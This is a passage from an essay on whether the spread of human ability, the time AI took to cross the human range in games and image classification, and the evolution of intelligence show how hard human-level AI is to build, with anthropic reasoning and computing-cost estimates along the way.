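Everyone has two copies of each place, so the average person carries 2q harmful copies there. For a rare variant, the variance of this number from person to person is also about 2q. If each copy lowers ability by a, the place contributes 2q × a² to the variance in ability. Adding up all n places gives

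variance = 2n × μ / (hs) × a² = U × a² / (hs)

where U = 2nμ is the number of new relevant mutations per person.

With U = 1, a = 0.1 and hs = 0.01, the variance is 1 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so the standard deviation is also 1. In this example, the average person carries 100 harmful variants, and about two-thirds of people carry between 90 and 110. Someone with 80 scores two units above average, and someone with 120 two units below.

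The formula has no term for the research effort needed to design a better brain. People would differ by the same amount whether designing a brain that performs one unit better took one researcher-year or a million. Within the model, the likelihood ratio between easy and hard progress is therefore exactly 1, so the spread of human ability favors neither.

We can't be certain that the model describes human intelligence, so the spread may still be evidence about how easy brains are to improve. Grace pointed out that this evidence is weaker the more likely mutation alone is to produce a wide spread. Suppose a wide spread is certain if brains are easy to improve, and has an 80% chance of arising from mutation alone if they are hard to improve. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, which raises a 50% probability that improvement is easy to 56%. If the chance from mutation alone is only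 50%, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 67%.

As an exception, Grace also allowed that the harm a single mutation does might be closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain. For example, if a brain's performance responds strongly to small changes of any kind, mutations would do more damage and engineers would have more to gain from small adjustments. Design difficulty would then affect the spread of human ability through the harm each mutation does.

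Even so, it would be hard to infer the difficulty from the spread. Doubling a quadruples the variance only if selection (hs) stays the same, and it probably wouldn't. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, reported a strong linear relationship between how much losing a gene lowers reasoning scores and how strongly selection acts against the loss. If hs doubles along with a, the variance only doubles. AI Impacts also doubts that harm and design difficulty are closely related, since breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, while adding a random part seldom makes it better. Researchers could test this by damaging artificial neural networks at random and checking whether those whose performance drops most are also the easiest to improve.

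### What genetic studies have found

Early evidence did not support the mutation account. In 2014, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* reported no association between the number of rare protein-altering variants people carry and their cognitive ability in childhood or old age.

Much larger samples gave different results. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used data on up to 321,843 unrelated participants in UK Biobank, a long-running health study of British volunteers. People who carried more of the rare variants that cut a protein short had less schooling, slower reactions and lower scores on a reasoning test. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single variant of this kind in one of a handful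 of genes can lower scores by roughly 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, while a common variant typically shifts them by less than 0.1.

These damaging variants explain little of the overall spread because so few people carry any one of them. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding part of the genome account for about 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance. They followed British children and found that these variants matter more early in life and at the bottom of the range. At age 4, the association with IQ was 3.9 times as strong near the 5th percentile as near the 95th, but this difference had disappeared by age 16.

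Common genetic variants account for more of the variance in reasoning scores than rare ones do. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people and attributed about 33% of the variance in reasoning scores to genetic differences. The blog post *Is missing heritability actually missing?* attributes 25% of this genetic variance to rare variants, which would be about 8% of all variance in the scores. For years of education, Wainschtein and colleagues found that rare variants made up about 43% of the genetic variance. Estimates for both traits need care, because where people live in Britain is related to both their ancestry and their schooling, and estimates that ignored this were too high. Some of the remaining variance in reasoning scores is noise, since the test has only 13 or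 14 questions and the same person's scores on different occasions correlate at about 0.6.

Harmful variants can become common when selection against them is weak, so the importance of common variants does not refute the mutation account. The frequency μ/(hs) is an average over many places in the genome. Under weak selection, chance eliminates most harmful variants and carries a few to high frequencies. The same blog post cites a median reduction in fitness of about 0.0001 per copy for variants that affect brain-related traits, a hundredth of the figure in the example above. With U still at 1, an effect on the trait of only 0.01 per copy would then produce a standard deviation of 1.

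These studies make it more plausible that damage causes much of the genetic spread, but they don't show that it causes all of it. When one version of a common variant is associated with higher scores, it could be a recent improvement or the undamaged version of a gene. Comparing human genomes with those of other apes would often show which version is older. AI Impacts notes that if new improvements to the brain's architecture were spreading quickly through the population, this would suggest that they are not too hard to find. That would be evidence about design, which the width of the range alone does not provide.

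### How long AI took to cross the human range

The narrow-band argument also implies that AI systems should take a long time to reach the level of a human beginner and then pass quickly from beginner to champion, and we can check whether they do.

Chess programs played at the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, but took about 49 years to surpass the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when one of the first complete chess programs had a beginner's rating of about 800 on the Elo scale, which converts differences in strength into expected results. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, who had 2851. AI Impacts had earlier estimated roughly 40 years for a slightly narrower range, from 1300 to 2800.

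Other board games are similar. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs had passed human beginners by 1987 but didn't reach the top until 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's highest-ranked player. An older AI Impacts estimate of around 25 years was for only most of the range, because programs had not yet crossed all of it. For checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts from 1956, when a program appeared on television, to 1994, when Chinook took the title from Marion Tinsley. Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, so the end date marks near-parity at best.

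| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years |
| Go | up to 19 years | 30 years or more |
| Checkers | under 10 years | about 38 years |
| Image classification | over 14 years | 3 years |

Many of the early dates are rough, and AI Impacts warns that the 1957 chess rating comes from a graph with no stated source. But even if the dates were off by five or ten years, AI would still have taken decades to cross the range of human ability in some tasks.

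Chess programs also seem to have kept improving at about the same pace as they passed the best humans. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and then by about 47 points a year until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. Programs and people are on different rating lists, so comparisons between them are approximate.

The bottom row of the table comes much closer to what the narrow-band argument predicts. In ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, AI went from untrained to trained human level between 2012 and 2015. But the human range is unusually narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner level from five people whose median accuracy was 81%, and its top level from the better of two annotators, who had practised on a few hundred images and made errors on 5.1%. Nobody makes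 a career of classifying ImageNet photographs, as grandmasters do of chess. If people did, the top human level might be higher and the crossing might have taken longer.

Chess champions have trained for decades. A reader of Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) pointed out that the long time AI took to cross the human range in chess might therefore reflect large differences in training and only small differences in general intelligence. A fairer test would compare people who had practised equally.

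How long AI takes to cross the human range also depends on the skill level at which the count begins. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best players in 2011. Weaker champions are already far above beginners, so AI Impacts guesses that AI took at least a decade to cross the whole range. Progress in Go also looks sudden over a short enough period. As Alexander recalled, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol.

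### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data persuasive and looked for an explanation that fit both. He thought mutation explained why people differ but did not solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

Alexander suggested that people may use only a small part of their brains' power when they play chess. He imagined a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second however powerful the computer is. If the brain evolved for moving through trees and has to imitate a chess machine just as indirectly, bad players might be close to the worst possible level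 while good players have found a more direct route. Driving fits this explanation less well, because it draws on vision and movement, which the brain handles directly, yet Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander also considered that a system might be superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others. A self-driving car may have instant reflexes and still fail on icy roads. Its average performance could then stay within the human range for years, even if each skill crossed that range quickly. He doubted that such averages would land in the human range as often as they seem to, but the idea still matters for general AI. If ten skills each take ten years to cross the human range and start two years apart, the whole set takes 28 years. Grace expected something like this, because she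 saw no reason why a general method should progress faster than narrow ones. A single general model that improves at everything at once would shorten the process.

Alexander thought the best explanation was that the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach 20 and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 years to reach 200. This matches AI's slow progress through the human range in chess and Go, but only because he chose numbers that produce that result and assumed a constant pace. The scale therefore restates the history of these games without explaining it.

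### Effort and the choice of tasks

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on how wide that range is and, as with any gain in capability, on how much effort goes in each year. Both sides of this debate treat the crossing time as a measure of width alone.

Computer chess shows how much the inputs to progress can change while programs cross the human range. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading program of 1984 had a rating of 1631 and ran on a 4 MHz processor. The program that passed human players in 2005 ran at 1,200 MHz, which is 300 times as fast, or about eight doublings. Grace estimated that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points, so faster clocks alone would account for roughly 250 to 490 of the 1,200 or so points that programs gained. Newer chips also do more work per clock cycle, and programmers found better methods. Without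 the faster chips, programs would have taken longer to cross the human range in chess, even though the range was just as wide.

The three-year crossing in image classification is ambiguous for the same reason. The range may take little work to cross, or it may take a great deal of work that researchers did quickly. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of the computing power and research behind each year's best system.

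Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, and its standard deviation is about 10% of the average. Doubling a brain's size is a change of about seven standard deviations, which would imply a rise of about two standard deviations in intelligence. She converted this very roughly into 300 Elo points per doubling, at least five times what chess programs gain. She called the correlations problematic, and the estimate extrapolates them far beyond the size of any real human brain. But unlike the width of the human range, the estimate relates performance to an input, so we could learn something from better data of this kind about how much input progress requires.

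The tasks with known crossing times are not a representative sample. One of Alexander's readers observed that people compare humans with computers only where both have a chance, so nobody holds a contest in compiling spreadsheets. Machines passed everyone at arithmetic almost as soon as they could do it, but that crossing seldom appears in the lists. Leaving out such cases makes crossings look slower. Crossings that AI has not finished are also missing, which makes crossings look faster. When AI Impacts compiled its early list, robots were still clumsy at handling objects, so there was no completed time to record. Adding more board games would correct neither bias. A fairer sample would choose its tasks before anyone knew how AI would do on them, and would include the unfinished crossings.

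*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to collect more crossing times, found that people test some programs only against experts. Nobody knows when AI passed the average person on those tasks.

### What the best humans prove

The best human performance sets a lower limit on what AI could eventually achieve, regardless of why people differ in ability. Einstein's brain was a physical system that ran on the energy in ordinary food, so a system of that size and energy use can do physics at his level. Anyone who claims that no machine could ever match him has to explain what a brain can do that no other arrangement of matter can.

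The true limit is probably higher, even for human brains. In the mutation example, the average person carries 100 harmful variants that each subtract 0.1 units, so someone with none would be ten standard deviations above average. In a normal distribution, the best of eight billion people would be only a little over six above. Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle reach a hundred standard deviations above average. Both figures assume that the effects of variants keep adding up far outside the observed range. Chen and colleagues found that the effects of rare and common variants add up in the adult population, but nobody knows whether this would continue outside that range.

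Chess programs have gone well past the human record. The highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882, which was 676 points below the best program of that year. A player that far behind would expect to score about 2% against the program. In 1957, the existence of grandmasters already proved that chess at their level was possible, but it did not show that machines would need 49 years to reach it.

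## The fact that intelligence evolved

Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible. Some writers argue from the evolution of the brain that engineers should be able to build such intelligence too, perhaps quite soon. They reason that natural selection turned simple organisms into people without foresight or a goal, whereas engineers can plan.

The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that neither evolution nor engineering can search through every way of assembling a device, because the number of ways rises exponentially with the number of parts. Both instead build in stages, which in evolution's case ran from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. Moravec concluded that if something evolved, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. He compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and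 insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and aircraft far surpassed these animals within a few decades of the first successful aeroplanes.

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more briefly: evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec thought machines might match humans by the next decade, while Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes "before long" to mean roughly within centuries, and the argument itself favours neither date.

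### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom found two different arguments here, which share their first two premises:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed that, the task must be "non-hard" for it.

The argument from problem difficulty, the chain of conditional steps described above, treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is manageable by any method. Its next premise (3a) is that if a task is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably complete it before too long.

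The argument from evolutionary algorithms proposes to copy evolution's method. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes random changes to a population of candidate designs, keeps the better ones and repeats. This argument needs only one more premise:

- 3b. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence.

Both arguments depend on premise 2, which uses "non-hard" in a specific sense. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence. If Hard Intelligence is true, Earth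 was extraordinarily lucky, and a computer that replayed its history would almost certainly not produce human-level intelligence.

### Why every observer sees a success

The most obvious evidence for premise 2, that intelligence evolved on the one living planet we know, is subject to an observation selection effect. All evolved observers will find that intelligence arose on their planet, whether it arises on most living planets or on one in 10^1000. The same kind of filtering kept Wald from seeing the planes that were shot down.

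Echolocation differs from intelligence in that people could have evolved on a planet without it. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding bats on Earth is 100 times as probable under the second hypothesis, so it should move our odds from even to 100 to 1 in favor of that hypothesis. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman warns that a naive engineer might conclude that sonar and intelligence are both about as hard as one would expect of something that took four billion years to evolve. This inference is sensible for sonar but suspect for intelligence, because we would find intelligence on our own planet however rarely it evolves.

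If the evidence is "observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet", its probability is 1 whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But we could also describe the evidence as "we exist", which seems far more probable if intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers disagree about which description to use.

### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and later learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How probable is heads before and after you learn this?

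Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among, which here is everyone God created. Waking up in a room is no evidence about the coin, because everyone does so whichever way it lands, so the odds stay even until you learn your room number. All the people are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as probable as tails, a probability of 100/101.

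Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it starts out 100 times as probable as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by a factor of 100, and the two effects cancel.

| | Odds before you learn your room | Odds after you learn it is 10 or lower |
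|---|---|---|
| SSA | even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SSA with SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | even |

The evolution of intelligence resembles the situation before you learn your room number. With a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, SSA doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, because everyone in that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our position. There would be roughly 10^1000 times as many under Non-hard Intelligence, so someone who began with even odds would end up favouring it by roughly 10^1000 to 1.

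Hardly any evidence could overturn odds like these. If biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by 10^24 to 1, a follower of SIA would still have odds of 10^976 to 1 against it. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a person should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though, because it counts only observers who see what we see, and we see no aliens. If intelligence were common and spread between the stars, someone might have colonised Earth before humans appeared. SIA therefore favours explanations that allow many civilisations like ours, none of which see aliens, for instance because interstellar travel is practically impossible. It also raises the probability that we live in a computer simulation, since simulations could contain enormous numbers of observers. Shulman and Bostrom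 conclude that under SIA intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not nearly as rarely as Hard Intelligence requires.

### The cost of favouring more observers

Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* because of cases like the Presumptuous Philosopher. In that thought experiment, physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Before they can run an experiment to choose between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as probable.

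Ken Olum, who defends SIA, accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories began with equal odds, but suggests that they might not, because a theory could be improbable in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković respond with a second case, in which both theories describe a universe of the same size and differ only in how densely observers populate it. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 that an experiment will favour the denser theory, and loses. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong result, so it shifts the odds by a factor of about a million. The odds began at a trillion to one in favour of the denser theory, so the philosopher still thinks it a million times as probable and takes the same bet again.

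This second case closely resembles the dispute about evolution. Hard and Non-hard Intelligence can imply the same number of planets with life and differ only in how many of those planets produce observers. Anyone who finds the philosopher foolish should therefore hesitate to use SIA to show that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that, oddly, SIA makes you certain of a universe with infinitely many observers like you if you give it any nonzero probability.

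Some philosophers accept these results. Chalmers calls himself fairly sympathetic to SIA. A complete record of life on Earth would not settle the dispute between SIA's defenders and critics, because they don't disagree about biology.

### Whether ordinary conditioning is enough

Perhaps we can simply use Bayes' theorem with everything we know, without special principles. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) develops a version of this view called Full Indexical Conditioning. In its thought experiment, we run a vast simulation of a universe in which observers may or may not arise. If none arise, the program reports that. If some do, it picks one at random and prints everything that observer knows. We then treat our own memories as such a printout.

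Call the observer Alice, and let ε be the tiny probability that any given observer has exactly her memories. In a universe with M observers, the probability that Alice exists is about Mε. The probability that the program picks her, if she exists, is 1/M. Multiplying the two gives ε, so the number of observers cancels out as long as there is at least one. Let N be the number of planets where life could arise, and let p be the chance that any one of them produces observers. Then

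probability of the evidence = ε × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

The part in the outer brackets is the probability that at least one planet produces observers. With a million suitable planets, it is almost exactly 1 whether p is one in ten or one in a thousand, so we can't use our existence to tell these values apart. It drops to 0.63 when p is one in a million and to 0.001 when p is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore evidence only against values of p well below 1/N.

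Our existence is equally expected under both hypotheses only if the universe is large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even under Hard Intelligence. If the success rate were one in 10^1000 and the universe had only a million suitable planets, it would be nearly certain that nobody existed, so our existence would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence. At that rate, the hypothesis remains plausible only if the universe contains something like 10^1000 suitable planets. Many cosmologists think that the universe is infinite, in which case even Hard Intelligence would produce observers somewhere. A success rate of one in a million is compatible with our existence in a much smaller universe, and it would still mean that almost every attempt to replay evolution failed.

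Ordinary conditioning also doesn't settle what counts as the evidence. An older method, Full Non-Indexical Conditioning, leaves out the random pick and applies Bayes' theorem to the bare fact that someone with Alice's memories exists. The probability of the evidence is then about Npε, which rises in proportion to p, much as it does under SIA. Brewer and colleagues calculate that if Alice starts out thinking every order of magnitude of p equally probable, her existence makes her 99.9% sure that life arises at more than one suitable site in a thousand. They regard this as the Presumptuous Philosopher's mistake. Their paper shows clearly that its conclusion depends on the random pick, but someone who sees no reason to include that step can still reject the conclusion.

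### Clever animals outside our ancestry

Biological evidence matters much more to people who reject SIA. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened again in another branch of the animal kingdom. So convergent evolution, in which the same ability evolves independently in separate lineages, is evidence that the ability is not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

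Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Yet Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes the bowl, returns to its den several times, then wraps its arms around the bowl and pulls out the cork. Our common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a crow called Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. According to Moravec, elephants have stuffed mud into the bells they were wearing so they could steal bananas at night.

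A hypothetical example shows how much such cases might matter. Suppose someone gives Non-hard Intelligence a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% according to where the near-impossible step lies: 20% for a step on the way to the first nervous systems, 15% for one between those and clever animals, and 15% for one between clever animals and humans. If octopuses and crows rule out the middle possibility and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged, the probability of Non-hard Intelligence rises to 50/85, or 59%. That still leaves a 41% chance that evolution needed extraordinary luck at one of the other two stages.

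Crows and people seem to have evolved complex brain circuits separately, but partly from components inherited from their common ancestor. Bird brains lack the layered neocortex in which mammals do much of their reasoning, but the wiring of an equivalent region looks similar. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports on studies of how this similarity arises. One team tracked developing brain cells in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos. The circuits developed at different times, in different orders and in different regions, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them independently. The studies also found shared stretches of DNA that influence the development of these regions. Ikerbasque, a Basque research foundation, adds that birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates, while most of their excitatory neurons,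 which pass information on, evolved separately.

Traits that evolved repeatedly may share a component that required great luck to evolve. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins that the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the ancestor we share with octopuses may likewise have made later intelligence possible. They also treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites some evidence that at least central nervous systems evolved separately in our branch of the animal kingdom and in the branch that includes insects and molluscs. If so, some of the possible luck would lie further back, in the evolution of neurons.

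Some shared luck matters less to engineers. Crows, octopuses and people all benefited from the same sun, geology and laws of physics. If those conditions are rare, then intelligence is rare too, and premise 2 is false. But AI developers don't have to recreate those conditions, so their rarity doesn't make intelligence harder to design. The rarity of intelligence across planets is evidence that it is hard to design only to the extent that it reflects luck in how brains evolved.

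Similar behaviour may also come from brains that work quite differently. Shulman and Bostrom compare clever animals to chess programs, which beat everyone at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. An octopus's brain might be a dead end in the same way. The review *Time in mind* describes tests in which cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, learned that the same cue meant different things depending on where and how they had learned it. To choose correctly later, they had to recall those circumstances, which resembles human memory for events. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) doubt that such resemblances show much. They argue that results consistent with a humanlike mental process can't rule out other explanations, and that complex behaviour may not need a complex mechanism. They think cognition is inseparable from the body it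 controls, so animals with very different bodies should have very different minds.

Opening a sealed bowl may show more about how octopuses use their arms and eyes than about general intelligence. If so, the argument from convergence is weaker, but it still has some force. Animals with very different brains solve new problems, which shows that this ability doesn't require a brain like ours.

The gap between clever animals and people is harder to assess, because no other living species has human-level intelligence. That may not mean the last step is hard, since the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species extinct and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Language is one candidate for a truly hard step. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that symbolic language and the genetic code were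 the two great obstacles on the way to technological societies. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, and each has to help maintain the other, so they must become established together. But even if language was nearly impossible to evolve, AI developers can train their systems on text people have already written.

### The computing cost of replaying evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also works only if there is enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to simulate every nervous system that has ever lived, running a billion years of evolution in one year.

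They started with insects. About 10^19 are alive at any time, and giving each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly yields 10^24. They multiplied this by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. Humans before farming add almost nothing, since fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each have fewer than 10^18 in total. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models take up to about 10^10, while models that simulate groups of neurons together might need only one operation per neuron. Finally, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life did:

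10^25 neurons × 10^9 (speed-up) × 1 to 10^10 operations = 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44, so its lower end seems to be about a thousand times too low for the figures given. Correcting it makes the task look harder, but even the published lower end was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and reach roughly 10^31, the published lower end.

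These figures are at most a loose upper bound, because evolution was not a directed search for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other things, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Engineers could select directly for intelligence, using gradually harder tests, and could score candidates without simulating their whole lives. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^34, that leaves 10^29, 10^24 or 10^9 operations per second. At the pace above, supercomputers would take almost 90 years to reach the highest figure, but the fastest one could already perform ten million times the lowest.

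The bound could also be too low. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment, which nature already provided for evolution. It also assumes that replaying one planet's history would be enough. If only one living planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, a developer should expect to need about a million replays, which raises the bound by six orders of magnitude.

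### From easy for evolution to easy for engineers

Even if evolution reliably produces intelligence, engineers may not find it easy to build. "Non-hard" means only that intelligence usually evolves on a planet full of animals in the time available. Building it could still require more computing power than anyone will have this century.

Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper bound on the difficulty of creating intelligence. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the problem should be much easier for engineers than it was for evolution. His examples of things that are hard for evolution but easy for modern societies include fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Evolution explores small changes across huge populations and many generations. People have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory and plan ahead.

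Engineers' advantage over evolution varies with the problem, as Shulman acknowledges, and Moravec had already described cases where it seemed small. By the 1970s, a program could do algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people with experience of them, but computers struggled with seeing, hearing and common sense, which come naturally to people. If evolution needed effort E and engineers are s times as efficient, engineers need effort E/s. We could in principle learn a great deal about E from biology, but we would need evidence about engineers to know s. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about premise 3a. Optimism about engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, and anyone optimistic enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that defeat evolution wouldn't need the argument.

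Moravec thought that intelligence depended largely on raw computing power. He estimated that a standard research computer was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision, and believed that electronics could close a gap of about a million within ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) raised the possibility that the ideas of the time might fall short of human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Machines did not match people in the following decade. Both sides could accept that intelligence had evolved, since they disagreed about whether engineers lacked computing power or ideas.

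Chalmers came to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, partly because of the selection effect. He prefers an argument from brain emulation, which would copy a working brain cell by cell in a computer. That approach doesn't require estimating how likely evolution was to produce intelligence, because engineers would start from a brain that already exists.

AI systems now provide more direct evidence than evolution does about what engineers can build. METR estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on well-specified tasks, so we already know that machines can have those abilities. We don't yet know how hard further gains will be, and evolution is a poor guide to that. Natural selection has produced no species far more intelligent than people, so even complete knowledge of how human intelligence evolved would give us no example of what it takes to go beyond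 it.

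## The timing of evolutionary steps

Every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, but we might learn more from the dates of evolution's main steps. If intelligence took 4 billion years to evolve here, perhaps it generally takes about that long.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter drew a bleaker conclusion from the dates. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, his argument compares the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth (about 4 billion years), the time Earth can support life (about 5.5 billion years on recent estimates), and the average time intelligence would take to evolve on planets like ours if they stayed habitable forever. Biologists have no direct way to estimate that average.

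Carter saw no reason why the speed of evolution should be related to the lifetime of the sun. It would therefore be a coincidence if the average time for a civilisation to evolve were close to 5.5 billion years, and it is probably far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, say 50 million years, most civilisations would appear early in their planets' histories, so we would expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. If it were far longer, almost no planet would produce a civilisation before becoming uninhabitable. The few civilisations that did appear would still have to do so within the habitable period, so they could appear about as late as ours did. Carter concluded that the average is far longer than the habitable period and that civilisations like ours are very rare.

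The strength of this conclusion depends on what we believed beforehand. Suppose we think the average time is equally likely to fall in each power of ten between a million (10^6) and 10^15 years. Our late arrival roughly eliminates the three powers below a billion years. Of the six that remain, one is near the observed time and five are above it, so the odds are about 5 to 1 that intelligence takes more than ten billion years on average. If we had set the upper limit at 10^100 years, the same evidence from Earth would give odds of about 90 to 1.

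### Picking locks against the clock

A deadline also hides the difficulty of individual steps. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example that the economist Robin Hanson devised in 1998, in which someone has to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials of ten numbers each, and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. Without a time limit, one set of results might be 0.00881, 0.0823, 1.096, 15.93 and 200.4 hours, and it would be easy to guess which time belongs to which lock.

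Now suppose each person has one hour to pick all five locks, and we hear only about those who succeed. One successful set of times might be 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easiest locks still took noticeably less time, but the other three took about equally long, although their usual averages differ by a factor of up to 100. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

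We can work out the size of this effect for a single evolutionary step. Suppose the step has the same chance of happening every year and would take an average of T years with no deadline. The probability density of a wait of t years is then e^(−t/T) / T, and the chance that the step happens within a window of W years is 1 − e^(−W/T). Dividing the density by this chance gives the distribution of dates among the successes. Its average is

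mean date given success = T − W / (e^(W/T) − 1)

For a window of 5.5 billion years, the results are:

| Average wait with no deadline (billion years) | Chance of success within the window | Mean date among successes (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 42% | 2.50 |
| 100 | 5.4% | 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.055% | 2.75 |

The dates reflect difficulty well for easy steps but hardly at all for difficult ones. Raising the average wait from 10 billion to 10,000 billion years makes success about 770 times less likely, but moves the mean date by only a quarter of a billion years. A step that is very unlikely to happen within the window is about equally likely to happen at any time in it, so the mean date approaches the midpoint.

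Knowing the exact date of a step would not help much in telling whether its average wait was 10 billion years or 10,000 billion. Wherever in the window the step fell, the likelihood ratio between the two would be between 0.75 and 1.3. To tell them apart, we would need to know on how many similar planets the step did not happen within the window.

### Counting the hard steps

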